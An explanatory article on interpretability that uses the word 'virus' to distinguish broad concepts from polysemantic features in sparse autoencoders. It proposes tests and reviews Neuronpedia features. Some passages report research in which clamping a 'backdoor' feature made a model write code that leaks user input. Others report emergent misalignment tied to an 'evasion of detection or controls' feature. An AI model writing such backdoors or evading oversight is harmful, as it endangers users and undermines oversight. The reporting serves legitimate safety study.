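# Telling a broad concept from a polysemantic feature in language models: the case of computer and biological viruses

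## Features, labels and words with several senses

A large language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and revises that list through a series of layers before making its prediction. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. In one of their main methods, they break the numbers down into components called features and give each feature a short description in plain English, such as "legal language" or "text in Korean".

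Some features respond to text from more than one domain. For example, a feature might be active on passages about computer viruses and on passages about influenza. The feature may represent one broad concept of something that gets into a host and multiplies there. It may instead represent two unrelated concepts, or merely respond to the word "virus" wherever it occurs. The description "viruses" would fit all three cases. Telling them apart requires terms from both machine learning and linguistics, and the two fields' terms are confusingly similar.

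### Why researchers look past single neurons

The list of numbers for one token at one layer is an activation vector, and in the simplest case each number is the output of one artificial neuron. Reading the vector neuron by neuron mostly fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several things that have no common concept, and they use the same word for a feature that behaves this way.

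The usual explanation for polysemanticity is superposition. On this hypothesis, a model represents more concepts than its vectors have dimensions by giving each concept its own direction, with the directions overlapping a little. Suppose the activation vectors have only two numbers, and the model has to represent three concepts. It can use three arrows 120 degrees apart: A at (1, 0), B at (−0.5, 0.87) and C at (−0.5, −0.87). When only A is present, the vector is (1, 0), which gives a reading of 1 along A and −0.5 along each of the others. Counting negative readings as zero recovers A exactly. When A and B are present together, the vector is (0.5, 0.87), and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. This still recovers the right concepts, but at half strength. The scheme causes little error as long as concepts seldom occur together, so it depends heavily on sparsity (each concept being absent from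 most text). The second number in the vector rises for B and falls for C, so anyone who studied that number alone would call it polysemantic.

A neuron can become polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues show this with a toy model that has no superposition, only a single on-off neuron and four kinds of input. The four kinds are equally common, never occur together, and each calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires on only the first kind, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average prediction error of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires on two kinds, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the error is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training to minimise error therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, so a component that responds to two unrelated things does not by itself prove that the model uses superposition.

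### What a sparse autoencoder does

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small separate network that researchers train on the activations of a finished language model. It tries to rewrite each activation vector **x** as a sum of a few directions taken from a large stock:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here **b** is a fixed offset, each **d**ᵢ is the direction of one feature, and fᵢ(**x**) is that feature's activation, meaning how strongly it is present on this token. The SAE's features together form its dictionary, and the number of features is the dictionary's width. In their largest run, Bricken and colleagues trained a dictionary of 131,072 features on a layer of 512 neurons.

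The network has two halves. The encoder computes the feature activations, and the decoder uses them to rebuild the vector. In the notation of Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, the two steps are

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{enc}(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_{dec})+\mathbf{b}_{enc}\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{dec}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})+\mathbf{b}_{dec}$$

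The SAE learns the matrices W and the offsets **b**. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, which leaves most features at exactly zero on most tokens. The feature directions are the columns of the decoder matrix. On the word "virus" in some sentence, a hypothetical feature number 8,000 might have an activation of 7.2, a few dozen other features might have smaller values, and the rest would be at zero. A full account of a feature has to fit both its encoder weights, which determine which tokens activate it, and its decoder column, which determines what it contributes to the rebuilt vector.

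Training pushes the SAE to lower a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) \rVert_1$$

The reconstruction term is the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The sparsity penalty is the sum of the feature activations, multiplied by a constant λ that the researcher picks. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a less accurate reconstruction. The researcher also has to hold the length of the decoder columns fixed, because otherwise training could lower the penalty just by shrinking every activation and lengthening every column to compensate.

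This loss has no term for meaning. Researchers hope that a sparse description will also be intelligible, and it often seems to be, but the sparsity penalty can also make features less intelligible. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two components of the model's activity nearly always occur together, at right angles to each other and each with strength 1. Two separate features would describe the pair with a total activation of 2. A single feature pointing halfway between them would describe the pair just as accurately with an activation of √2, about 1.41, and would therefore incur a lower penalty. Training thus favors merging them, whether or not a person would call them one thing. Minegishi and colleagues object on related grounds to the common practice of judging SAEs by reconstruction error and sparsity, since neither measures whether a feature separates the meanings of a word.

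A model might be fundamentally composed of its features, or features might be a convenient description that researchers impose afterwards. Bricken and colleagues say they are agnostic on this question, although they take the fact that similar features recur in different models as a sign that features have some existence beyond any one model.

### Where the labels come from

An SAE produces numbered features without names. A person can name a few by reading the text that activates them, but dictionaries are too large to label entirely this way. The one mapped in *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) has 16,384 features. The paper describes a common shortcut, which is to give an ordinary language model examples from the training data that activate a feature and ask it to label what they have in common. This label is also called the feature's explanation.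 Researchers can score it by checking how well it predicts the feature's activity on other text.

Asking a language model what a set of passages has in common biases the label toward a shared theme, because the model will usually find one. In a mixture of passages about malware and influenza, the word "viruses" already appears in the text and can serve as that theme. The label also doesn't show which examples the model was given. If all of them happened to be medical, the label may be "viral infections", which omits the computing half of what the feature responds to.

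### Polysemy is about words, polysemanticity about features

Falkum and Vicente, in *Polysemy*, give the standard linguistic definitions: a polysemous word form has two or more related senses, a homonymous one has two or more unrelated meanings, and a monosemous one has a single meaning. Polysemy is thus a fact about a language and its speakers, while polysemanticity is a fact about a component inside a particular trained model. Minegishi and colleagues make the same distinction, using "polysemous" for words and "polysemantic" for activations.

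A neuron can be polysemantic even when no single ambiguous word links its inputs, as with the one that responds to Korean text and academic citations. A word with several meanings can also activate a feature that has only one, such as a feature that responds only to the financial sense of "bank".

Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, point out that a neuron active on both "financial bank" and "river bank" could be responding to the shared written word. The standard reading is that it stores two unrelated concepts in compressed form. However, a model receives the same token in both sentences and needs the surrounding text to determine its meaning, so some components may detect "bank" before, or apart from, that step. Such a component is a word-form detector with one consistent function, and a researcher who counts it as two compressed concepts has overestimated the amount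 of superposition.

Interpretability researchers tend to call any word with more than one meaning "polysemous". Ait Hou and Hwa's running example, for instance, is "bank", which linguists cite as a homonym, a word whose meanings are unrelated. This loose usage is harmless for many purposes, but it causes problems here because everything difficult about "virus" comes from its senses being related.

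### "Bank" and "virus"

The two meanings of "bank" share a spelling by accident, but other words acquire a second sense from the first. Yurchenko, Lopukhina and Dragoy (2020), in *Metaphor Is Between Metonymy and Homonymy*, distinguish two ways this happens. In metonymy, the new sense names something closely associated with the old one, as when "rabbit" names both the animal and its meat. In metaphor, the new sense rests on an analogy between different domains, as with the mouth of a child and the mouth of a cave. Metaphorical senses can become very different from the original sense, so Yurchenko and colleagues place them closer to homonyms than metonymic senses are.

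"Virus" is a metaphor of this kind, and its origin is unusually well documented. In *Experiments with Computer Viruses*, Cohen (1984) reports that he conceived the first virus on November 3, 1983, as an experiment for a weekly seminar on computer security, and demonstrated it there on November 10. He credits the name to Len Adleman, his professor at the University of Southern California. According to the university's account (Zandi, 2014), Cohen realised in Adleman's class that a program that copied itself into other programs would spread like a disease.

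DShield's *Computer viruses are celebrating their 40th birthday (well, 54th, really)* traces the use of "virus" for software to a 1970 short story by Gregory Benford, before Cohen and Adleman used it. It credits Cohen with what was almost certainly the first formal definition in an academic publication. *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987), the journal version of his work, repeats that definition, in which a virus is a program that can "infect" other programs by altering them to include a copy of itself, possibly an evolved one. Infection is essential to the definition, so Cohen excludes worms, which travel through networks but do not insert themselves into other programs.

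The analogy with biology brought a family of related words into computing along with "virus". In a companion text, *Cure of Computer Viruses*, Cohen (1984) uses the analogy to move from preventing viruses to curing them, and his other writings mention disinfected files and "viral antibodies".

The two senses of "virus" share a schema, which Coulson describes in *Analogic and Metaphoric Mapping in Blended Spaces* and takes from the linguists Gilles Fauconnier and Mark Turner. An unwanted agent invades a host, infects it, replicates and uses the host's resources, and the result is more viruses and a weakened host. She adds that the mapping is systematic but incomplete, since much of what people know about viruses and health has no counterpart in computing. Some computer viruses don't fully fit even the shared schema. Cohen describes one that would compress program files to save disk space,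 and would ask the user's permission first. It is a virus by his definition because it infects and replicates, but it is hardly unwanted. In everyday usage, people also apply "computer virus" to malicious software in general, including programs that never copy themselves.

Linguistics has no clean test for whether "virus" has one meaning or two. Falkum and Vicente describe a standard check, which is to use a word in both senses at once and see whether the sentence sounds odd, as "Arthur and his driving license expired yesterday" does. "The nurse and her laptop both caught a virus" also sounds somewhat odd, which suggests two senses rather than a single general one. But small changes of wording can remove the oddness, and the check does not distinguish related senses from unrelated ones. Theorists disagree even about plain verbs. Ray Jackendoff held that "keep" has different meanings in "keep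 the money" and "keep the crowd happy", while Jerry Fodor held that it has one meaning and that the context creates the apparent difference. Liu (2025), in *Polysemy and Philosophy*, adds that the criteria for calling senses related (speakers' intuitions, a word's history, the way the mind stores it) can give conflicting answers for the same word.

The meanings of a homonym like "bank" have little in common, so a component that responds to both is probably detecting the written word or combining unrelated things. With "virus", the spelling and part of the meaning vary together, because the word usually appears with talk of hosts, infection and spread in both domains. A feature that responds to both kinds of virus could equally be detecting the word form, representing self-copying invaders in general, or combining two unrelated functions. Reading more sentences that contain the word will not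 separate these explanations. Deleting "virus" from the text is not enough either, because "infected" and "disinfect" also belong to both domains.

### Conceptual stability

The claim that a feature encodes a broad concept is well supported if the feature is conceptually stable, meaning that it responds to the same concept across contexts, activation strengths, corpora and dictionaries. A supposed feature for self-copying invaders, for example, should respond in a security bulletin as it does in a virology textbook. Its weak activations should fit the concept as well as its strongest ones do, since a label based on the strongest examples can miss what the feature responds to at lower strengths. The pattern should also hold in corpora other than the one that suggested the label, and a similar feature should appear when researchers train another SAE on the same model, although a wider dictionary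 may replace one feature with several narrower ones.

Bricken and colleagues set a similar standard for a useful decomposition. A description of when a feature is active has to make sense on varied data, including artificial examples built to test it, and the effects of changing the feature have to agree with the description. Consistency alone does not meet that standard, because a feature could behave identically in every corpus and at every strength just by detecting the letters v-i-r-u-s.

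## What a feature that responds to both kinds of virus could be encoding

Suppose an investigator finds a feature that is active on both a passage about a computer virus and one about influenza. At least five accounts of the feature fit this observation. They make different predictions about what else should activate it, so the investigator can choose between them by testing the feature on text where those predictions conflict.

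### Five hypotheses

On the word-form hypothesis, the feature detects the written word "virus", perhaps along with close relatives such as "viral" and "antivirus". It should respond equally to the word in a hospital report and in a security bulletin, but not to a description of an infection that never uses it. A word and the idea behind it can have separate features in the same model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found one feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the word "alone" and another that responds to a person's wish to be alone, including in sentences like "He needs some time to himself".

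Under the infection hypothesis, the feature encodes a single concept that applies in both domains: an agent that enters a host, copies itself and spreads. It should respond to pathogens and to computer worms, which fit this description even though Cohen's definition of a virus excludes them. It should not respond to poison, which harms the body without multiplying in it.

On the two-concepts hypothesis, the feature encodes two unrelated concepts, one from computing and one from biology. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a neuron as polysemantic if two distinct concepts each activate it strongly, and if intervening on those activations changes the model's behaviour in ways associated with both. The requirement about behaviour is stricter than common practice, which looks only at what activates the neuron. But the concepts only have to be distinct, as computer viruses and influenza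 are, so even a perfect detector of self-spreading infection could count as polysemantic. The two-concepts hypothesis needs the stronger condition used in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), which requires the concepts to be unrelated.

This hypothesis is worth taking seriously for sparse autoencoders as well as for neurons. According to *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026), autoencoders that do best on sparsity and reconstruction routinely learn features that mix several concepts. Mixing also occurs in image classifiers. In *MonoQPM* (2026), Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues trained classifiers on a mixture of bird and car photographs. The classifiers described each class with a handful of features, and some features were used for both bird species and car models. When the researchers grouped the images by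 which internal units were active behind each of these shared features, the birds and the cars always fell into separate groups.

Separate groups alone do not prove that the concepts are unrelated, because virology papers and security bulletins would presumably produce different internal patterns even on the way to a concept they shared. The bird and car case is convincing for two further reasons. The researchers chose the two sets of photographs because their classes were very unlikely to share a concept. Splitting the mixed features also removed false activations, which let the classifier reach the same guaranteed accuracy with shorter lists of candidate classes.

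The one-domain hypothesis is that the feature belongs to one field and is only weakly active in the other. For example, an infectious-disease feature might respond faintly to malware. Templeton and colleagues found that features generally fit their labels less well as activation weakens. Their Golden Gate Bridge feature, for instance, responds weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. They suggest that activation strength might track the model's confidence that a concept is present, or that weak activations might mark related but less central cases. They also suggest that the autoencoder might have separated the features imperfectly, that overlapping directions might interfere with each other, or that the label might be slightly wrong. A faint response to malware could therefore reflect a real relation in meaning or just noise, and Templeton and colleagues do not expect very weak activations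 to mean much.

On the threat hypothesis, the feature responds to a wide class of dangerous things that includes both kinds of virus. Templeton and colleagues describe a feature this broad, which is active on texts about drugs, credit-card theft, slurs, violence and abuse. When a user asked Claude 3 Sonnet how to make methamphetamine, this feature had the largest estimated effect on whether the model began its refusal with the word "cannot".

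The table below shows what each hypothesis predicts for a feature that has already responded to both kinds of virus. The entries are not measurements. "Strong" means close to the feature's maximum, and the one-domain column assumes the home domain is infectious disease.

| Text | Word form | Self-spreading infection | Two unrelated concepts | One domain (disease) | Threats in general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
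| "virus", computing sense | strong | strong | strong | weak | strong |
| "virus", medical sense | strong | strong | strong | strong | strong |
| "pathogen" | none | strong | strong | strong | strong |
| "computer worm" | none | strong | strong | weak or none | strong |
| "firewall" | none | none or weak | strong if one concept is computer security, none if it is malware | none | weak |
| "bone fracture" | none | none | strong if one concept is medicine, none if it is infectious disease | none | moderate |
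| "poison" | none | none | strong if one concept is medicine, weak or none if it is infectious disease | weak or none | strong |
| "financial contagion" | none | moderate or strong | none | weak or none | strong |

"Pathogen" and "computer worm" are the words that test for a word-form feature, and "poison" separates infection from threats in general. The one-domain hypothesis shows up as a difference in strength between the two senses of "virus". On a feature whose maximum is 10, for instance, readings of 9 in medicine and 1 in computing would suggest a disease feature, whereas 9 and 7 would not. (These numbers are invented.)

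The infection and two-concepts hypotheses are harder to distinguish. If the two unrelated concepts are computer security and medicine, the feature will respond to "firewall" and "bone fracture", which an infection feature would not. But if they are malware and infectious disease, the feature will behave just like an infection feature on every computing and medical text in the table. Only "financial contagion" would then distinguish the two hypotheses, and thousands of further examples from computing and medicine would not help.

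"Financial contagion" is also an imperfect test, because "contagion" is a word from medicine and a disease feature might respond to the word alone. A better test is a passage with no medical vocabulary in which one bank defaults, its lenders fail as a result, and then their lenders fail too.

Templeton and colleagues ruled out other explanations in much the same way for a different feature, which responded to a misspelt variable name in a Python program. The feature also responded to similar bugs in C and Scheme, so it was not specific to Python. It did not respond to typos in English prose, so it was not a general typo detector. It also responded to division by zero and to invalid input to a function, so it was not limited to typos in code. They concluded that the feature represents a broad variety of errors in code, but did not claim that it covers every kind.

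### Can an umbrella concept be invented for any pair of topics?

One objection to the infection hypothesis is that people can invent a concept to cover any two topics. Birds and cars both move and come in recognisable types. The neuron in the small language model that responds to Korean text and academic citations could be detecting "text that most English readers skip". If a feature encodes a single concept whenever somebody can name one, then no feature is polysemantic, and no evidence could favour the two-concepts hypothesis.

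*Metaphors are a Source of Cross-Domain Misalignment of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Shu and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature of the open model Qwen3-32B under the heading "high-stakes / critical stuff". Phrases that activate it include "deliver lifesaving", "sensitive financial information" and "dissertation defense". The label may well be right, since a dissertation defence is a high-stakes event for the candidate, but it is broad enough that it would also fit many mixtures of unrelated text.

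Conversely, a feature described as polysemantic may encode a single broad concept. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) illustrates polysemanticity with a neuron that encodes both "competitive sports" and "strategic competition", but one could just as easily call this a neuron for competition. The two descriptions aren't enough to tell whether it encodes one concept or two.

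The natural reply to the objection is that a real concept must predict the feature's responses in domains that were not used to propose it. An investigator who came up with "self-spreading infection" after reading about computing and medicine would have to write down what the concept implies for another domain, such as banking, before checking the feature's activations there. The prediction needs negative cases as well as positive ones. The feature should be active on a chain of bank failures that spreads from lender to lender, and inactive on a single bank that collapses because its director stole the deposits. A threat feature would respond to both passages. The description "computer viruses or biological viruses" fits the original examples perfectly but predicts no activation in banking, so a response to the chain of failures would count against it.

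Crime could be another new domain. Hu and colleagues give the example that calling crime a "virus" draws attention to diagnosis and prevention, while calling it a "beast" draws attention to cages and punishment. A word-form feature would respond to "virus" here too, so the test passage should describe crime spreading from one street to the next without using the word.

Success on such a test is fairly strong evidence, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a feature's activation density, the share of tokens on which it is active, is 1 in 10,000 (again an invented number). The chance that it is active somewhere in a random passage of 20 tokens is then 1 − 0.9999²⁰, or about 0.2%. The chance that it would respond by coincidence to both the bank failures and a rumour spreading through a school is about 4 in a million, if the two are independent. In practice a coincidence would be more likely,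 because the investigator chose these passages for their resemblance to infection, and they may resemble text about disease in other ways that the investigator overlooked.

If the feature doesn't respond to other instances of the proposed concept, the result is harder to interpret. *A Geometric View* describes a fault called feature absorption, in which a feature for a broad concept is inactive on some of the concept's instances. The sparsity penalty encourages this because it is larger when a broad feature and a narrow one are both active on the same text than when only one is. A real infection feature might therefore be inactive on computer worms because the dictionary has a separate feature for them. It might also not respond to bank failures because the model's concept of infection covers only organisms and machines. That concept would be narrower than the one the investigator proposed,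 but it could still be a single concept.

So the reply answers the objection in only one direction. A response in a new domain is strong evidence for a broad concept, but the lack of a response is only moderate evidence against one. The reply also depends on the investigator not revising the umbrella concept after seeing the results. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) takes a similar position on breaking up models in general, arguing that experiments can falsify the hypothesis that a particular set of features is useful.

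### Where the answer depends on grain

No experiment could settle some disagreements, because they are about how finely to divide concepts. Each of these concepts is broader than the one before it: "program that copies itself", "agent that infects a host", "harmful thing that spreads", and "threat". The infection and threat hypotheses are two points in this series, and a real feature could fall anywhere between them.

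Researchers have not agreed on when to count a feature as one broad concept rather than several separate ones. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) strictly defines features as units that cannot be separated into simpler factors. By that definition, an infection feature that researchers could split into a malware part and a disease part would not be a feature. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues, 2023) instead presents a method that breaks a polysemantic neuron into several directions and lets the user set how finely to separate the concepts.

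The strict definition seems too demanding for practical use. Templeton and colleagues' smallest dictionary has a single feature for San Francisco, which corresponds to two features in the middle dictionary and eleven in the largest. It would be odd to conclude that the original feature combined eleven unrelated things. Another feature in the smallest dictionary responds to trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and even wormholes. One can call this a single concept of transit infrastructure or a family of related concepts, and it matters little which.

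Other questions about a virus feature have definite answers, however many concepts one takes the feature to represent. For example, an investigator can test and report whether it activates on the chain of bank failures, poison, or the bone fracture.

### Evidence that models hold concepts across domains

There is reasonable evidence that language models form concepts that extend across domains, which makes the infection hypothesis more plausible. None of this evidence concerns viruses directly, and the three cases below differ considerably in what they show.

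The oldest example is a feature of Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to discussions of backdoors in code, which are hidden ways into a program that bypass its normal access controls. Templeton and colleagues found that it also responds to pictures of hidden cameras, hidden audio recorders, advertisements for keyloggers (tools that secretly record typing) and jewellery with a concealed USB drive. They had trained the autoencoder on text alone, so pictures were a new domain in the sense that the reply to the umbrella objection requires. They also clamped the feature, holding its activation at a high value while the model ran, and the model wrote a program with a backdoor that opened a network port and sent the user's input to it.

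The pictures rule out the word-form hypothesis, since a photograph of a hidden camera does not contain the word "backdoor". They also make it unlikely that the feature encodes two unrelated concepts, because the pictures and the code fit a single idea of secret access. The other two hypotheses remain open. Templeton and colleagues chose the pictures by hand, mostly from Wikimedia Commons, so the set can't show how many pictures of hidden devices leave the feature inactive, or how many unrelated pictures activate it. The pictures would exclude the one-domain hypothesis only if they activated the feature about as strongly as code does. The feature could also encode a wider class, since "covert surveillance" describes the pictures better than "backdoor" does.

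Models may also represent related senses without any shared feature. "Immunity", like "virus", has a medical sense and other senses outside medicine. Templeton and colleagues found a cluster of features for immunity in legal and social contexts near the immunology feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, but well apart from the medical clusters. The relation between the senses appears as closeness between the directions of different features. Finding separate features for computer and biological viruses therefore would not show that the model treats the two as unrelated.

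The second case comes from research on analogy. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, give an exact definition of a stable concept. A network *f* represents a concept invariantly if

$$f(t(x)) = f(x) \quad \text{for all } t \in \mathcal{T}$$

where *x* is any input that expresses the concept and 𝒯 is a set of changes that preserve it, such as translation into another language. For self-spreading infection, 𝒯 would have to include moving the infection from a hospital ward to an office network. No real model is likely to satisfy the equation exactly, so in practice researchers measure how similar the two sides are.

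Opiełka and colleagues prompted Meta's Llama 3.1 with several worked examples of a relation, such as "big" paired with "small" for the concept "antonym". Each relation appeared in English, in another language and as a multiple-choice question. They scored the model's attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, by how closely their outputs came to being alike for prompts that shared a concept and different for prompts that didn't. They then added up the outputs of the three highest-scoring heads to make a "concept vector".

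In the 70-billion-parameter version of the model, the vector for "antonym" was fairly stable. Its mean similarity was 0.8 between languages and 0.7 between open-ended and multiple-choice questions, where 1 would be a perfect match. The prompts for "previous" and "next" asked, for example, for the next day of the week or for the word beside a marker in a jumbled row. No attention head scored above 0.16 on these two concepts, while the best score for verbal concepts like "antonym" was 0.75. The model still answered 98% of the questions about familiar lists correctly and 62% of those about marked rows. A model can evidently handle a concept well in two settings without representing it the same way in both, so good performance on computer and biological viruses would not prove that a shared concept exists.

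The "antonym" vector is stable between languages, which rules out a word-form detector. Prompts for different concepts gave less similar vectors than prompts for the same concept, which counts against a wider class such as "puzzles about word pairs". All the antonym prompts had the same relation by design, so there were no unrelated topics for the vector to combine. The one-domain hypothesis is harder to apply, because languages and question formats are not subject areas. For "previous" and "next", the hypothesis that fails is the counterpart of the infection hypothesis, that a single concept lies behind all the settings. That conclusion is provisional, because the researchers looked only for linear representations and note that the model might encode these concepts in some other way.

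The antonym result is somewhat circular, because the researchers selected the heads for the same stability they then reported. Later experiments by the same team help address this. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) extended the work to seven concepts and four models, and tested the effect of adding the vectors to a model's activity on new prompts. When Llama 3.1 70B was prompted to translate "salty" into French, adding the antonym concept vector raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 to 54 percentage points, whichever format the vector came from.

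Opiełka and colleagues compared concept vectors with function vectors, which they built from the heads that most affect the model's answers. A function vector built from multiple-choice prompts mainly raised the probability of an opening bracket, by 53 points, rather than that of any antonym. In each of the four models, the five best heads for concept vectors and the five best for function vectors had none in common. So finding a stable concept does not show that the concept normally produces the answers. They suggest that the heads behind concept vectors may detect a concept while other heads act on it, or may just be a backup. The same caution would apply to a virus feature that passed every test in the table.

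The third case is the closest to "virus" because it involves metaphor. Hu and colleagues studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on harmful answers in one domain starts giving harmful answers in others. They suspected that metaphors in the training text spread this behavior between domains. For instance, "bypass" literally means to go around an obstacle, but the word is used in both medical advice and computer security.

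To test this, they took 19,000 harmful medical answers and used a language model to identify 49,772 metaphors in them. They masked the metaphors in one copy of the data and the same number of random tokens in another. They trained Qwen3-32B on each copy and asked both models questions about security and law. A language model graded the answers for harm. The model trained with metaphors masked gave misaligned answers to 28.8% of the security questions, compared with 47.1% for the model trained with random tokens masked. In law, the figures were 19.3% and 28.0%. The effect was much smaller in an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, where the figures were 35.2% and 37.0% in security and 44.2% and 47.0% in law.

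These results support a role for metaphor, but the size of the effect is uncertain. On a standard test set, only 49% of the expressions the metaphor detector picked out were metaphors, and it found only 45% of the metaphors present. Random tokens also include many words like "the" and "of", whereas metaphors tend to be nouns and verbs, so part of the gap could come from removing words that matter more, metaphorical or not. Grading errors are less of a worry because they would make the gap look smaller than it is. In a check against human judgements, the grader wrongly marked answers as seriously harmful more often for the metaphor-masked model (11.1%) than for the other (2.9%).

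Hu and colleagues compared the model's feature activations on security questions before and after the harmful medical training. Feature 13504 was among the most relevant to misalignment. They label it "Evasion of detection or controls", and its top tokens include "evade", "evasion" and "avoid". They class it as a global feature, meaning that it is associated with misaligned answers both inside and outside the training domain. Masking the metaphors reduced the rise in activation across the global features. Raising the activation of 13504 made the original model's answers more misaligned, but intervening on it did not significantly reduce misalignment in a model that had already had the harmful training. It seems that the feature can contribute to misaligned answers but is not the only thing that sustains them.

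The variety of top tokens for feature 13504 rules out a detector for a single written word, and the feature's association with misaligned answers in both medicine and security makes it unlikely to be specific to one domain. The evidence that it doesn't encode two unrelated concepts is weaker, because Hu and colleagues identified the feature by its link to misaligned answers, and a feature that combined evasion with something else could have the same link. For the same reason, the feature could encode a wider class, such as wrongdoing in general. To help settle this, researchers could test the feature on harmful advice without evasion, such as an openly recommended overdose, and on evasion without wrongdoing, such as a moth whose colouring hides it from birds. If the feature encodes evasion, it should be inactive on the overdose and active on the moth.

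## Comparing a virus feature's label with the words it promotes

An investigator can use the weights of the model and the autoencoder to calculate which words a virus feature makes more likely as the next token, then compare these promoted words with the feature's label. This check takes the least compute because it doesn't require running the model on any text. Labels usually come from passages that activate the feature, so the comparison tests whether the label also fits the feature's effect on the model's output. If the label and the promoted words disagree, the label may be leaving something out.

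### From a direction to a list of words

A language model's last step uses an unembedding matrix, which has one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The model multiplies its final activation vector by each row, number by number, and adds up the results. This gives every token a score, called a logit, and tokens with higher logits are more probable as the next token. To find a feature's promoted words, an investigator puts the feature's decoder direction through the same step. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, write this as

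$$\mathbf{w} = W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(\mathbf{v}_f)$$

where **v**_f is the feature's direction, LayerNorm is the rescaling that the model applies before its last step, and W_U is the unembedding matrix. The highest entries of **w** belong to the promoted words and the lowest to the suppressed words. A stronger activation scales the scores without changing their order, so a feature has one list of promoted words for every context.

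This technique is called the logit lens. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in *interpreting GPT* (2020) to see what a model would predict if it stopped at an intermediate layer. Bloom and Lin applied it to the features of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, in *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens* (2024).

In an invented example, activation vectors have two entries, the first for computing and the second for medicine. The unembedding rows are (1.6, 1.0) for "infection", (1.5, −0.2) for "malware" and (−0.5, 1.5) for "hospital". A feature for computing alone, with direction (1, 0), gives these words scores of 1.6, 1.5 and −0.5. A feature that mixes the two fields, with direction (0.8, 0.6), gives them 1.88, 1.08 and 0.5. "Infection" comes first in both cases because the word belongs to both fields. Only the score of "hospital" clearly separates the two features.

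The list is less informative in early layers, because it leaves out whatever the later layers do with the feature. Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, write the full effect of a small change in a feature's activation *a* on the logits **y** as

$$\frac{\partial \mathbf{y}}{\partial a} = U^{\top}\Big[\prod_{k=l+1}^{L}(I+J_M^k)(I+J_A^k)\Big]\mathbf{v}$$

Here **v** is the decoder direction, Uᵀ is the unembedding matrix, *l* is the feature's layer and *L* is the last layer. Each later layer passes the feature on unchanged (the identity matrix *I*) and adds its own responses (the two *J* matrices). The logit lens keeps only the *I* terms, so it omits the responses of forty layers for a feature in layer 1 of a 42-layer model, and nothing for a feature in the last layer. Lee and colleagues report that many features, especially in earlier layers, promote scattered or uninterpretable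 tokens. Their method adds the later layers' responses and uses the encoder weights to estimate which input tokens activate a feature.

The first layers are a partial exception. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measured how often the tokens that most activate a feature also appear among its promoted words. In Google's Gemma 2 models, the overlap was high for many features as early as layers 0 and 1. One likely reason is that some models, including GPT-2 and Gemma 2, use the same vector for a token at the input and output. A feature that detects a token soon after it enters the model will then point towards the same token in the output.

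### Virus features on Neuronpedia

Neuronpedia is a public website with a page for each feature in many published dictionaries. The table below gives thirteen of its records for features with labels about viruses, malware or infection. Layer numbers start at 0. The "rise / fall" column gives the sizes of the scores for the most promoted and most suppressed tokens. "Unreadable" means the top tokens have no evident theme.

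| Model and feature | Layer | Width | Label (shortened) | Promoted words | Rise / fall | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, 16092 | 1 | 24,576 | malware and ransomware | "malware", "ransomware", "infections", "hacking" | 1.30 / 0.80 | 0.005% |
| GPT-2 small, 5209 | 7 | 24,576 | malware and ransomware | "bytes", "malware", "ware", "infection", "outbreak" | 1.05 / 0.82 | 0.019% |
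| GPT-2 small, 22574 | 7 | 24,576 | infectious diseases and their transmission | "infection", "virus", "toxin", "spores", "pathogens" | 1.47 / 0.87 | 0.166% |
| Gemma-2-9B, 2720 | 1 | 16,384 | viruses and viral infections | "Vir", "Virgin", "virtu" | 1.05 / 0.50 | 0.396% |
| Gemma-2-9B, 8776 | 9 | 16,384 | antivirus software and system protection | "malware", "antivirus", "Virus", "persky" | 0.75 / 0.36 | 0.248% |
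| Gemma-2-9B, 14857 | 35 | 16,384 | computer viruses and security issues | "virus", "malware", "antivirus", "infected", "antiviral" | 1.16 / 0.49 | 0.236% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 89688 | 15 | 131,072 | viruses and related biological concepts | unreadable | 0.08 / 0.06 | 0.010% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 13670 | 20 | 32,768 | malware-related activities | "infection", "infect", "infected", "malware", "virus" | 0.25 / 0.16 | 0.135% |
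| Gemma-2-27B, 87283 | 10 | 131,072 | viruses (three versions) | unreadable | 2.39 / 3.25 | 0.020% |
| Gemma-2-27B, 124758 | 10 | 131,072 | computer viruses and antivirus programs | unreadable | 1.40 / 1.38 | 0.016% |
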